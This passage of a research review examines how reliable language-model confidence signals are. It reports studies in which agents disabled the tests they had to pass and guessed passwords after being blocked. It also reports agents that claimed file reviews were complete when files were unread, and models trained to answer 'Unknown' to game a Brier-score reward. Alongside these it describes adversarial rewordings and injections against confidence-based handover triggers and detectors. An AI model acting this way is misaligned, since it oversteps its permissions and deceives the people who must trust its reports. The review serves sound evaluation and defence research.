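| Synonyms | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Words replaced, swapped or removed | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
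| Words replaced, swapped or removed | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Words replaced, swapped or removed | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Added words, chosen to lower confidence | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Added words, chosen at random | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Added words, chosen to lower confidence | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| Added words, chosen at random | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 5.9% | 20.6% |

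The paper's headline figure, a fall in average confidence of up to 30%, comes from the largest single case, a drop of 29.5 points for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning. The published percentages for that case fit only if the model answered 11 of the 200 questions correctly before the attack, which is oddly low and probably worse than guessing. The other headline figure, that up to 100% of right answers changed, has the same weakness, since the percentages in one of the cases behind it imply only seven right answers.

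The changed answers are weak evidence of an attack on confidence, at least on Llama-3-8B, because random words changed almost as many answers as carefully chosen words did. The averages in the table are better evidence. They combine many answers that lost no confidence with some that lost a lot. Synonyms lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by 18.5 points on average.

The harm this does to a trigger depends on how many answers cross the threshold. If an attack pushed 30% of the 760 released answers in the example below it, the human would receive 468 cases instead of 240, and only 12 of the 228 extra cases would be errors. In practice the share of errors might be higher, because Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence fell most on questions where the answer also changed. Some of those answers had gone from right to wrong, so the lower confidence was a useful warning.

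Many of the attacks had little effect on verbal confidence because it hardly reacts to changes in the question. When the researchers removed words from the questions one at a time, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even with most of the words gone. Such scores therefore carry little information about the question. But explicit instructions to be more or less confident caused very large shifts, and a prompt that urged confidence also did damage in tests by Bakman and colleagues.

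Common defences worked poorly, and some distorted the model's confidence on questions that nobody had attacked. Two of them, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM, alter the prompt before the model reads it to try to break up the attacker's wording. Neither weakened the attack much. In one setting, paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on unattacked yes-or-no questions by 25 points, which could itself cause missed handovers. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt, altered the stated confidence on 72% to 100% of unattacked questions. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts usually missed more than half of the successful attacks.

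Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They argue that such attacks are possible but can raise confidence less, because models already state high confidence. That holds on average, but a trigger depends on the confidence of each individual answer, and a wrong answer at 85% needs only ten more points to reach a 95% threshold. The four models they tested also date from 2023 and 2024, so the effects may differ in size on current models.

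### Wrong answers that keep their confidence

An attacker can get an error accepted without raising the model's confidence, by making the model wrong while its confidence stays the same. Obadinma and Zhu tested this on film-review questions that other researchers had altered to mislead models. The alterations reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%.

Adversarial text can read naturally. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for natural rewordings of exam questions that keep the meaning but make a wrong option more probable. One such rewording turned a bare equation into a sentence about doubling a number. They used 347 MMLU questions on which all seven of their models ranked the right option first. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong option with a false or misleading explanation.

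| Model | Success with the original wording | Success with the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

On GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the original wording succeeded less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and rewording usually raised the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. Reasoning questions were more vulnerable than recall questions.

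Counting a question as failed if any of 30 attempts fails can make the attack look stronger than it would be against a single answer. If the attempts are independent, Qwen's 36.9% could mean that every question fails 1.5% of the time, since 1 − 0.985³⁰ is about 0.37. It could also mean that 36.9% of questions fail every time and the rest never do. Measuring agreement across samples would expose the rare failures in the first case but miss the repeated failures in the second.

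The rewordings also may not always keep the original meaning. A language model checked this, and the reported error rate of zero comes from that same model. Two people reviewed a sample, and of the pairs the model had accepted, one rejected 23% and the other 32%.

The experiments did not test whether any uncertainty signal would flag the wrong answers, but the method suggests that token probabilities would most easily catch the attacks that barely work. The search raises the probability of the wrong option, and that same probability becomes the measure of confidence once the model picks that option. Suppose a model gives 90% to the right option and 10% to a wrong one. If an attack moves the split to 45% and 55%, the model gives a wrong answer with low confidence, and most triggers would catch it. If the attack moves the split to 10% and 90%, the wrong answer has the same confidence that the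 right one had before.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, extended the idea to newer models that answer from supplied documents. Only the wording of the question changed. The table shows how often three of the models gave answers faithful to the documents, before and after an adapted version of SECA:

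| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94% / 72% | 100% / 76% | 72% / 22% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96% / 82% | 100% / 90% | 92% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% / 84% | 100% / 86% | 86% / 48% |

The largest losses come from documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge. Even a true answer counts as a failure if it ignores such a document, so the first two columns are a better guide to ordinary errors.

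About 23% of the failures on the commercial models involved abstention (refusing, hedging or claiming that the documents lack the information) rather than a confident error. A trigger that treats hedging as uncertainty could catch many of those. The share was 33% to 56% on open models, where some attacks pushed the model towards declining to answer. Sharma and colleagues did not measure confidence on the remaining failures, and they left larger reasoning models for later work.

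### Detecting an attack from its entropy

Some attacks lower a model's entropy, here the spread of its probabilities for the next token. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that force a model to write a particular text, through either instructions hidden in the input or poisoned training. The model is almost certain of every token in the forced text, so entropy stays close to zero. An ordinary uncertainty trigger would treat this output as highly reliable, but *DualSentinel* treats a long run of such certainty as a warning.

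The detector sees the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and raises a first alert when entropy is steady and averages less than 0.01. If the top token has probability 1 − ε and the other 19 share the rest equally, the entropy is

−(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln ε + ε ln 19

For ε = 0.001, this comes to 0.001 + 0.007 + 0.003 = 0.011. The alert therefore requires roughly 99.9% certainty on consecutive tokens. Harmless text such as a stock phrase can also reach that level, so the system runs the model again with a changed task. A stock phrase usually disappears in the second run, whereas forced text tends to reappear.

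Averaged over the attacks in each test, the detector caught 92% to 99% of attacks on open models, with false alarms on 4% to 13% of harmless requests. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it caught 92% to almost 100%, with false alarms on 0% to 5%. The paper describes the false alarm rate as near zero, which fits only some of these results. When attacks are rare, even a 5% rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, a detector that catches 96% of them at a 5% false alarm rate raises 96 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

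False alarms might also be more common on models whose post-training has made them nearly certain of ordinary answers. The tests did not include an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors the prompt, rather than the answer, for a lasting rise in entropy. It targets jailbreaks (attacks that make a model comply with a harmful request) that add program-written text after the request. The model's predictions of what comes next tend to become less certain over that added text.

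The detector first measures the typical entropy of the operator's own fixed instructions. It then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's prompt as a distance Z from that level, and keeps a running total:

W = max(0, previous W + Z)

An alarm sounds when the running total of the tokens' distances reaches a threshold, such as 10. Brief rises cancel out. The total never drops below 0, so distances of +1, −2, +1 and −1 give totals of 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the next tokens each score +1.5, the total passes 10 at the seventh.

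The test used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts on each of six open models, with the prompts chosen so that average perplexity could not distinguish the two groups. The new detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91. The best version of an older method, which looks for short stretches of improbable text, scored between 0.77 and 0.91 and beat the new detector on one model. For Llama-2 7B, the published figures imply that the new detector caught about 84% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. On that model, a running total of each token's improbability had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.878 for one based on entropy. Most of the gain therefore came from adding up small changes over many tokens.

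This detector needs access to token probabilities, and its threshold depends on a sample of normal traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only text added to the end of a user's prompt, not instructions hidden in retrieved documents. They warn that an attacker could look for text that barely changes the entropy.

Neither detector is designed for the natural rewordings described earlier. These contain no forced text and no added block with unusual entropy, so there is little reason to expect either detector to flag them. Neither test included attacks that only lower verbal confidence.

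Combining several kinds of evidence may cover more cases. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a defence using entropy, uncertainty and geometric features together worked better than one using any of them alone, including on unfamiliar datasets. On familiar datasets, the combined defence cut the success rate of attacks by up to 62%. That figure measures only how often attacks succeed, so it does not show whether a threshold on the model's confidence would still work under attack.

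## Can an agent tell partway through a long task that it is failing?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent cannot undo a mistake, it completes a 50-step task 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task only 8% of the time. An agent could be 95% confident at every step, and perfectly calibrated, yet still fail most 50-step tasks.

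Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it, which improves these odds. But they also assume in later steps that earlier ones were correct. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their own past errors are in the context, and that telling them to check their work does not fully solve the problem. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), past errors no longer have this effect when models reason before they answer.

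An agent that hands over a task at step 10 of 80 saves 70 steps of work and may stop before it has deleted a file or sent an email, whereas a handover at step 80 can only stop people from relying on a bad result. Handing over early requires a score that predicts, from the first part of the work, whether the whole task will fail.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change about 100 lines of code on average. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). This second copy could read the code but not run it. In one version of the final review, the researchers prompted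 it to look for bugs first.

| Average estimate / AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| After the work | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
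| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Nearly all the estimates were far too high. Gemini's reviews predicted 77% success when the true rate was 22%. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are not statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's advance estimates runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

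Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the chance of success was estimated in advance at 45% because the agent might not have the exact name of a setting. After reading the patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful ones (46 points against 38). A fixed threshold for stopping would therefore have different effects at different stages. At 50%, Claude's average task would continue at the first check and stop at the second, whether or not it was going to fail.

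Looking for bugs reduced every model's calibration error, including Claude's, which fell from 0.37 to 0.24. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so an operator could get the same benefit by lowering every score by a fixed amount. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on broken patches, which improved the ranking, but the improvement was again not statistically significant.

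The change would still matter for a trigger with a fixed threshold. If the trigger sent every patch with an estimate below 70% to a human, it would miss 72% of the broken patches after an ordinary review and 45% after a search for bugs. The search for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

### Confidence halfway through a search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's confidence at each stage of a long task predicted whether its final answer would be right. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. The analysis used runs of at least 11 steps.

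Halfway through the runs, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended with a correct answer. No signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Token probabilities did worse than stated confidence throughout, and combining the two did not help.

The gap between 77% and 31% is an imperfect measure of overconfidence, because the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information. A step can be 77% likely to find something useful in a task that is 31% likely to succeed. Li and colleagues also asked one of the models how likely its current line of search was to lead to the right answer. The ranking was again weak early on and improved sharply near the end, so the evidence that the signal arrives late is stronger than the evidence for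 the size of the gap.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction, because confidence in a search that the agent later abandons does little to predict whether its final answer is right. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach". For one model, AUROC was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last change of direction, depending on the difficulty of the question, and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. This rise fits the explanation, but the later steps are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more evidence. An operator watching a run also cannot tell which change of direction will be the last.

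Confidence at the halfway point was more useful on command-line tasks, where three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because commands alter files and make it harder to start again. But in the coding tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, halfway estimates for two of the three models were close to chance. The two studies differ in their models, their tasks and who gave the estimate, so it is unclear for which kinds of task confidence gives an early warning of failure.

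How researchers test a signal can also make it look more useful than it is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small model learned to predict at each step whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based game. Failed attempts were longer, so most late steps belonged to failures. Over all steps, a score that only counted the steps so far predicted the outcome at least as well as the model's confidence did.

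Over the first three steps, where counting doesn't help, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. The trained model was not detectably better than before at telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task. In a second game it was detectably better at this, but only in the first few steps.

### When should the agent hand over?

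Li and colleagues also report what happens when confidence below a fixed threshold counts as a prediction of failure. The table applies their average results to 1,000 browsing tasks, of which 620 fail:

| When the trigger checks | Threshold | Failing tasks caught (of 620) | Successful tasks interrupted (of 380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | about 385 | about 180 |
| Halfway | 90% | about 595 | about 335 |
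| At the end | 80% | about 285 | about 15 |
| At the end | 90% | about 470 | about 65 |

With the 90% threshold, triggering a handover halfway through a task is barely better than handing over every task. Applied at the end, the same threshold still catches three-quarters of the failures and interrupts far fewer successful tasks.

A browsing agent that waits until the end of a task to check its confidence wastes little except computation, because a search changes nothing outside the agent. Li and colleagues compared agents that paused to rethink whenever their confidence dropped with agents that finished and then started again if their final confidence was low. The second approach produced more right answers in a similar number of steps.

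Waiting is much riskier when the agent sends emails, deletes files or spends money, because the harm may come before the confidence score becomes informative. An early handover must then rely on other evidence. In one small test, Li and colleagues had a second model look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the task, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

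A final confidence score also doesn't make the rest of the agent's report reliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models on reviews that required them to read every file. The models left at least one file unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap.

Sometimes an agent has clear evidence that it can't finish and continues anyway. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles in the way of software repairs, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. They tested eight models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6% of runs produced enough evidence to show this, after seven or eight steps on average. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued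 until they reached the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests that they had to pass.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. With the tool, agents also made ten unnecessary handovers, giving up on faults that would have cleared on another attempt. About a quarter of the requests for help left out something the human needed, usually what the agent had already done.

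Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a program that reminded the model to review its options whenever it detected a telltale combination of error messages. The model then handed over 42% of blocked runs, up from 16%. Neither change relied on a confidence score. This approach works for obstacles that produce recognisable error messages, but not for a wrong belief that produces none.

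### Why sampling again can miss an inherited error

Long factual answers show how such a belief can spread. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write long answers and another model check each claim on the web. In Qwen3-4B answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a claim was unsupported 39% of the time after a supported claim and 60% of the time after an unsupported one. The ratio of the second rate to the first rose with model size, from 1.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 at 8 billion.

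This pattern alone does not prove that one error causes the next, because some parts of a topic are harder than others. Chakrabarti therefore used a larger model to steer the smaller one away from tokens to which the two models gave unusually different probabilities. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims, so many of the errors were avoidable. However, an operator who has the larger model could use it to write the answer instead.

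The paper's title overstates the problem with larger models. On one set of questions, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from about 63% to 72%. The larger model's accuracy fell more but was far higher throughout.

Later errors were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it does not show how many of them a particular threshold would miss.

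Repeated sampling becomes less useful for detecting an error once the agent has recorded it. Suppose an agent has an even chance of misreading the date 1978 as 1987 at step 3. Ten samples at that step would probably split between the two dates, so semantic entropy would be high. But if the agent writes 1987 in its notes and continues, ten samples at step 30 would all start from those notes. They would probably agree on an answer that depends on the wrong date, and semantic entropy would then be low.

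Taking more samples at step 30 does not help the agent detect the error. Sampling estimates the probability the model assigns to each answer, and those probabilities do not depend on the true date. If 99% of the probability is on answers that use 1987, there is about a 90% chance that ten samples will all use it, whether or not 1987 is correct.

Running the whole task again could reveal the misreading, because a new run might read the date correctly. Li and colleagues tested this with eight complete runs per question. On two models, semantic entropy across the final answers had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for the confidence stated at the end of a single run. Eight runs take eight times as much compute as one, and the method can't detect a failure until they finish. It also misses any error that occurs in every run.

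Asking different models does not always help either. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before the coding tasks began, whether the work would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Asking the user when the request is unclear

Some tasks go wrong because the request leaves something out. If a user asks for a shirt without giving a size, an agent can be confident that it is choosing a good shirt and still buy the wrong one. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore asked the agent to score both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. If the uncertainty score was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for clarification.

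The tests used five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. On the household tasks, the agents correctly chose whether to ask 68% of the time on average, compared with 58% when they gave a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, the figure rose from 32% to 49%, which is still no better than chance.

Matsnev's main result is a 73% improvement in F1 on the household tasks. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked one. The average F1 was 0.68, but an agent that always asked a question would score 0.67. Across all the tests, agents completed 28.6% of tasks with a single score and 27.0% with two, possibly because the extra instructions distracted them.

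The action scores were too high to use as probabilities. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the methods and test sets. Matsnev concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but that operators need to recalibrate them before using them as probabilities.

Even the ranking can be misleading. On the household tasks, multiplying the confidence scores from all of a run's steps gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but Matsnev still got 0.92 to 0.94 after replacing the scores with random numbers. Like a product of token probabilities, this product shrinks with length, and failed runs were longer, so it mostly measured length. (The paper's formula takes a geometric mean, which would hardly depend on length, so these results presumably come from the plain product.) Ranking runs by length gives no early warning, because all runs still in progress at step 20 have taken the same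 number of steps.

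## What happens when confidence itself is rewarded in training?

A model's confidence is usually a by-product of training for something else, but some developers reward it directly. One approach rewards a model when its answers to the same question agree. This needs no answer key, but it can make the model highly confident in wrong answers. Another approach scores the model's stated confidence against the right answer, to correct the overconfidence that ordinary post-training tends to produce. This usually improves calibration, but it can also teach a model to stop trying to solve hard questions.

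### Rewarding agreement without checking the answer

The most common reward of this kind is a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and each response that gives the most common final answer earns 1, whether or not that answer is right. Every other response earns 0. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically how training with this reward affects a model.

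They start from a standard training objective: the average reward, minus β times a measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's. A large β keeps the model close to where it was. The best solution has a known form. It multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer therefore gain a factor of e^(1/β) before the rescaling, and the others gain nothing. If the majority answer had probability p, a full update changes it to

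new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose the most common answer to a question is wrong and 40% of samples give it, so its odds are 0.67. Three full updates raise the odds to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, or probabilities of 64%, 83% and 93%. If 35% of samples gave the right answer at the start, only 4% do after the third update.

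Agreement across samples now reflects confidence in a wrong answer. Before training, the chance that ten samples would all give the same wrong answer was about 1 in 10,000. After three updates, it is nearly 1 in 2. If the remaining 25% of the original samples all gave the same third answer, semantic entropy fell from 1.08 to 0.30.

He and colleagues prove that, as the updates continue, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1. Their theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes some minimum progress. They state that the remaining gap to 1 shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, but their proof gives that rate only for full updates. Real training uses smaller updates, which approach the same limit more slowly. With β = 1, a full update late in the process leaves 37% of the gap, while one that goes a tenth as far leaves 94%.

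In the theorem, each change is also measured from the latest version of the model. If the penalty always pulled the model back towards the original instead, the wrong answer in the example would settle at 64%. But this would offer little protection with a small β. At β = 0.1, the same answer would settle above 99.9%.

To check the theory, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. For each problem, the same answer remained the most common throughout training. Its share of the samples rose from 7% to 15% at the start to 80% to 91% by step 20 and at least 98.5% by step 50.

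If every question followed this path, the model would end up always giving the answer it gave most often at the start. If that answer was right on 60% of the questions, accuracy would end at 60%. This could be higher than before, because the original model gave its most common answer only some of the time. But agreement would be 100% on every question, so as an uncertainty signal it would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a calibration error of 0.40.

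### The reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues next trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without post-training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under the majority-vote reward, accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first rose at least as fast as in training with the true answers. It then fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. A long run with the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

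They also compared five rewards, none of which checks the answer:

| Reward | What it pays for | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
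| Token-level entropy | A narrow spread of probability at each token | Repetitive text |

Rewarding the product of token probabilities favours short answers, because the product shrinks with length. He and colleagues suggest that averaging over the tokens would reduce this problem. In their formulas, however, the trajectory-level reward is already such an average, and training on it led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average. Many systems use the geometric mean of token probabilities as an uncertainty signal, and this reward is its logarithm, so the repetition also makes the text score as confident on that signal.

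The decline begins at different times in different models. Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps as a base model but lasted longer after supervised fine-tuning. At the end of training, more than 80% of the rewards for a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters still matched those that the true answers would have given.

He and colleagues tested whether early gains in accuracy come from the model correcting its mistakes. They trained the small Qwen model on 25 problems, one per run, using the trajectory-level reward. In 22 runs, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

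Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to wrong majority answers. In three Qwen3 models, the share of correct majority answers fell steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when they left out the questions with wrong majority answers. Identifying those questions requires an answer key, so they also tried a method that obtains true answers for only 20% of the questions. Small classifiers choose which ones from the model's activations, the lengths of its responses and the spread of its answers. This method closed much of the gap to training with a full answer key. Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen questions did not prevent the collapse.

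### Why larger training sets can do more harm

He et al. repeated the majority-vote training with between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Accuracy on other problems stayed stable with 32 or 128 training problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while the rewarded answers became less accurate. In three repetitions, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

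A model's confidence can be unsound on its training problems even when its accuracy on other problems is stable. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which nearly every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answers to these problems were all wrong, and agreement approached 100%. Accuracy on two outside tests improved nonetheless. An agreement-based trigger would have released nearly all of the wrong answers to the 32 problems.

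He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, and found that its overall probabilities changed less. But their theorem describes one question at a time, so it does not explain why a model would fail on many questions together. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that affect all the answers at once.

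Ding's model has N yes-or-no questions. Each has a parameter of its own, and one shared parameter moves all the answers towards "yes" or all towards "no". In a real model, the shared parameter could be a preference for a certain number or format. With three samples per question, majority voting pushes the answer to a question by an average of

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the current probability of "yes". A positive F pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The push is zero at p = 0.5, strongest at about 0.79 (or 0.21 in the other direction) and weak near certainty.

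If half the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their effects on the shared parameter cancel out. But sampling is random, so the parameter soon drifts slightly to one side, say towards "yes". Questions the model is still unsure about then push the parameter harder towards "yes" or less hard towards "no", which increases the drift. The drift stops when most answers are nearly certain.

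The outcome therefore depends on whether the answers become certain before the drift is large enough to change them. Each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, so the answers settle more slowly in a larger set. The shared parameter receives a signal from every question and doesn't slow down. By the time the answers settle, the drift has grown by a factor of about

exp(λ² × N × ln[F* ÷ F₀])

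Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, F* is the maximum push (0.096) and F₀ is the push at the start. If λ is 0.1 and the model begins 62% sure of each preferred answer, the drift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 questions and about 170 with 1,000. In simulations with these values, half the runs with around 536 questions collapsed. In collapsed runs, the model gave the same answer to every question and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, while the majority-vote reward reached 0.999.

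Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that judged whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. The network never collapsed when it was built without any parameter that could shift all the answers together. Adding such a parameter back caused collapse, which became more common as the parameter's effect grew. In the ordinary version, larger training sets and less certain starting models made collapse more likely.

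These tests support the mechanism, but the theory does not yet predict collapse reliably. Measurements taken before training ranked the networks well by risk (AUROC 0.87) but underestimated how often they would collapse. Yes-or-no predictions based on them were right no more often than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though the theory predicted almost no growth in the drift. Ding did not test a pre-trained language model.

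A possible remedy is to reward a balance between "yes" and "no" across the questions. In the small network, this stopped the answers from becoming identical, but accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were balanced and highly confident, but unrelated to the task. A monitor that checks only for identical answers would not detect this failure.

### Scoring stated confidence against the truth

With an answer key, training can reward honest confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign. A right answer costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c². If the model has a 30% chance of being right, the average cost is

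0.3 × (1 − c)² + 0.7 × c²

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57. For any chance p of being right and stated confidence c, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the stated confidence, but the model can lower it by changing its answers. The term is 0.21 if the model is right 30% of the time and zero if it is always wrong. A model that answers every question with "Unknown" and states 0% confidence therefore gets a perfect Brier score.

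In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four collections of mathematics and reading questions. When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four.

The obvious remedy is to add a reward of 1 for each right answer. If the Brier score is subtracted with weight k, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right receives an average reward of p − k × p(1 − p). With k = 1, this equals p², which always rises with p. With k = 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average −0.12 for trying, but would get 0 for giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

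The table shows the effect on accuracy for a set of reading questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed some of the source texts:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

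At weight 2, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on harder questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model answered some questions "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. At the same weight, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, even though the model got only about a third of the hard questions in the second set right. An incentive to give up therefore does not guarantee that this behaviour will appear and be reinforced during training.

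Tan and colleagues identify rewards that avoid the incentive. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Reporting confidence honestly gives the highest expected reward if f rises with c, g falls, and their slopes are in the ratio (1 − c) to −c. If f is also at least as high as g as c approaches zero, better answers always have a higher expected reward. The Brier combination meets the last condition only when its weight is at most 1.

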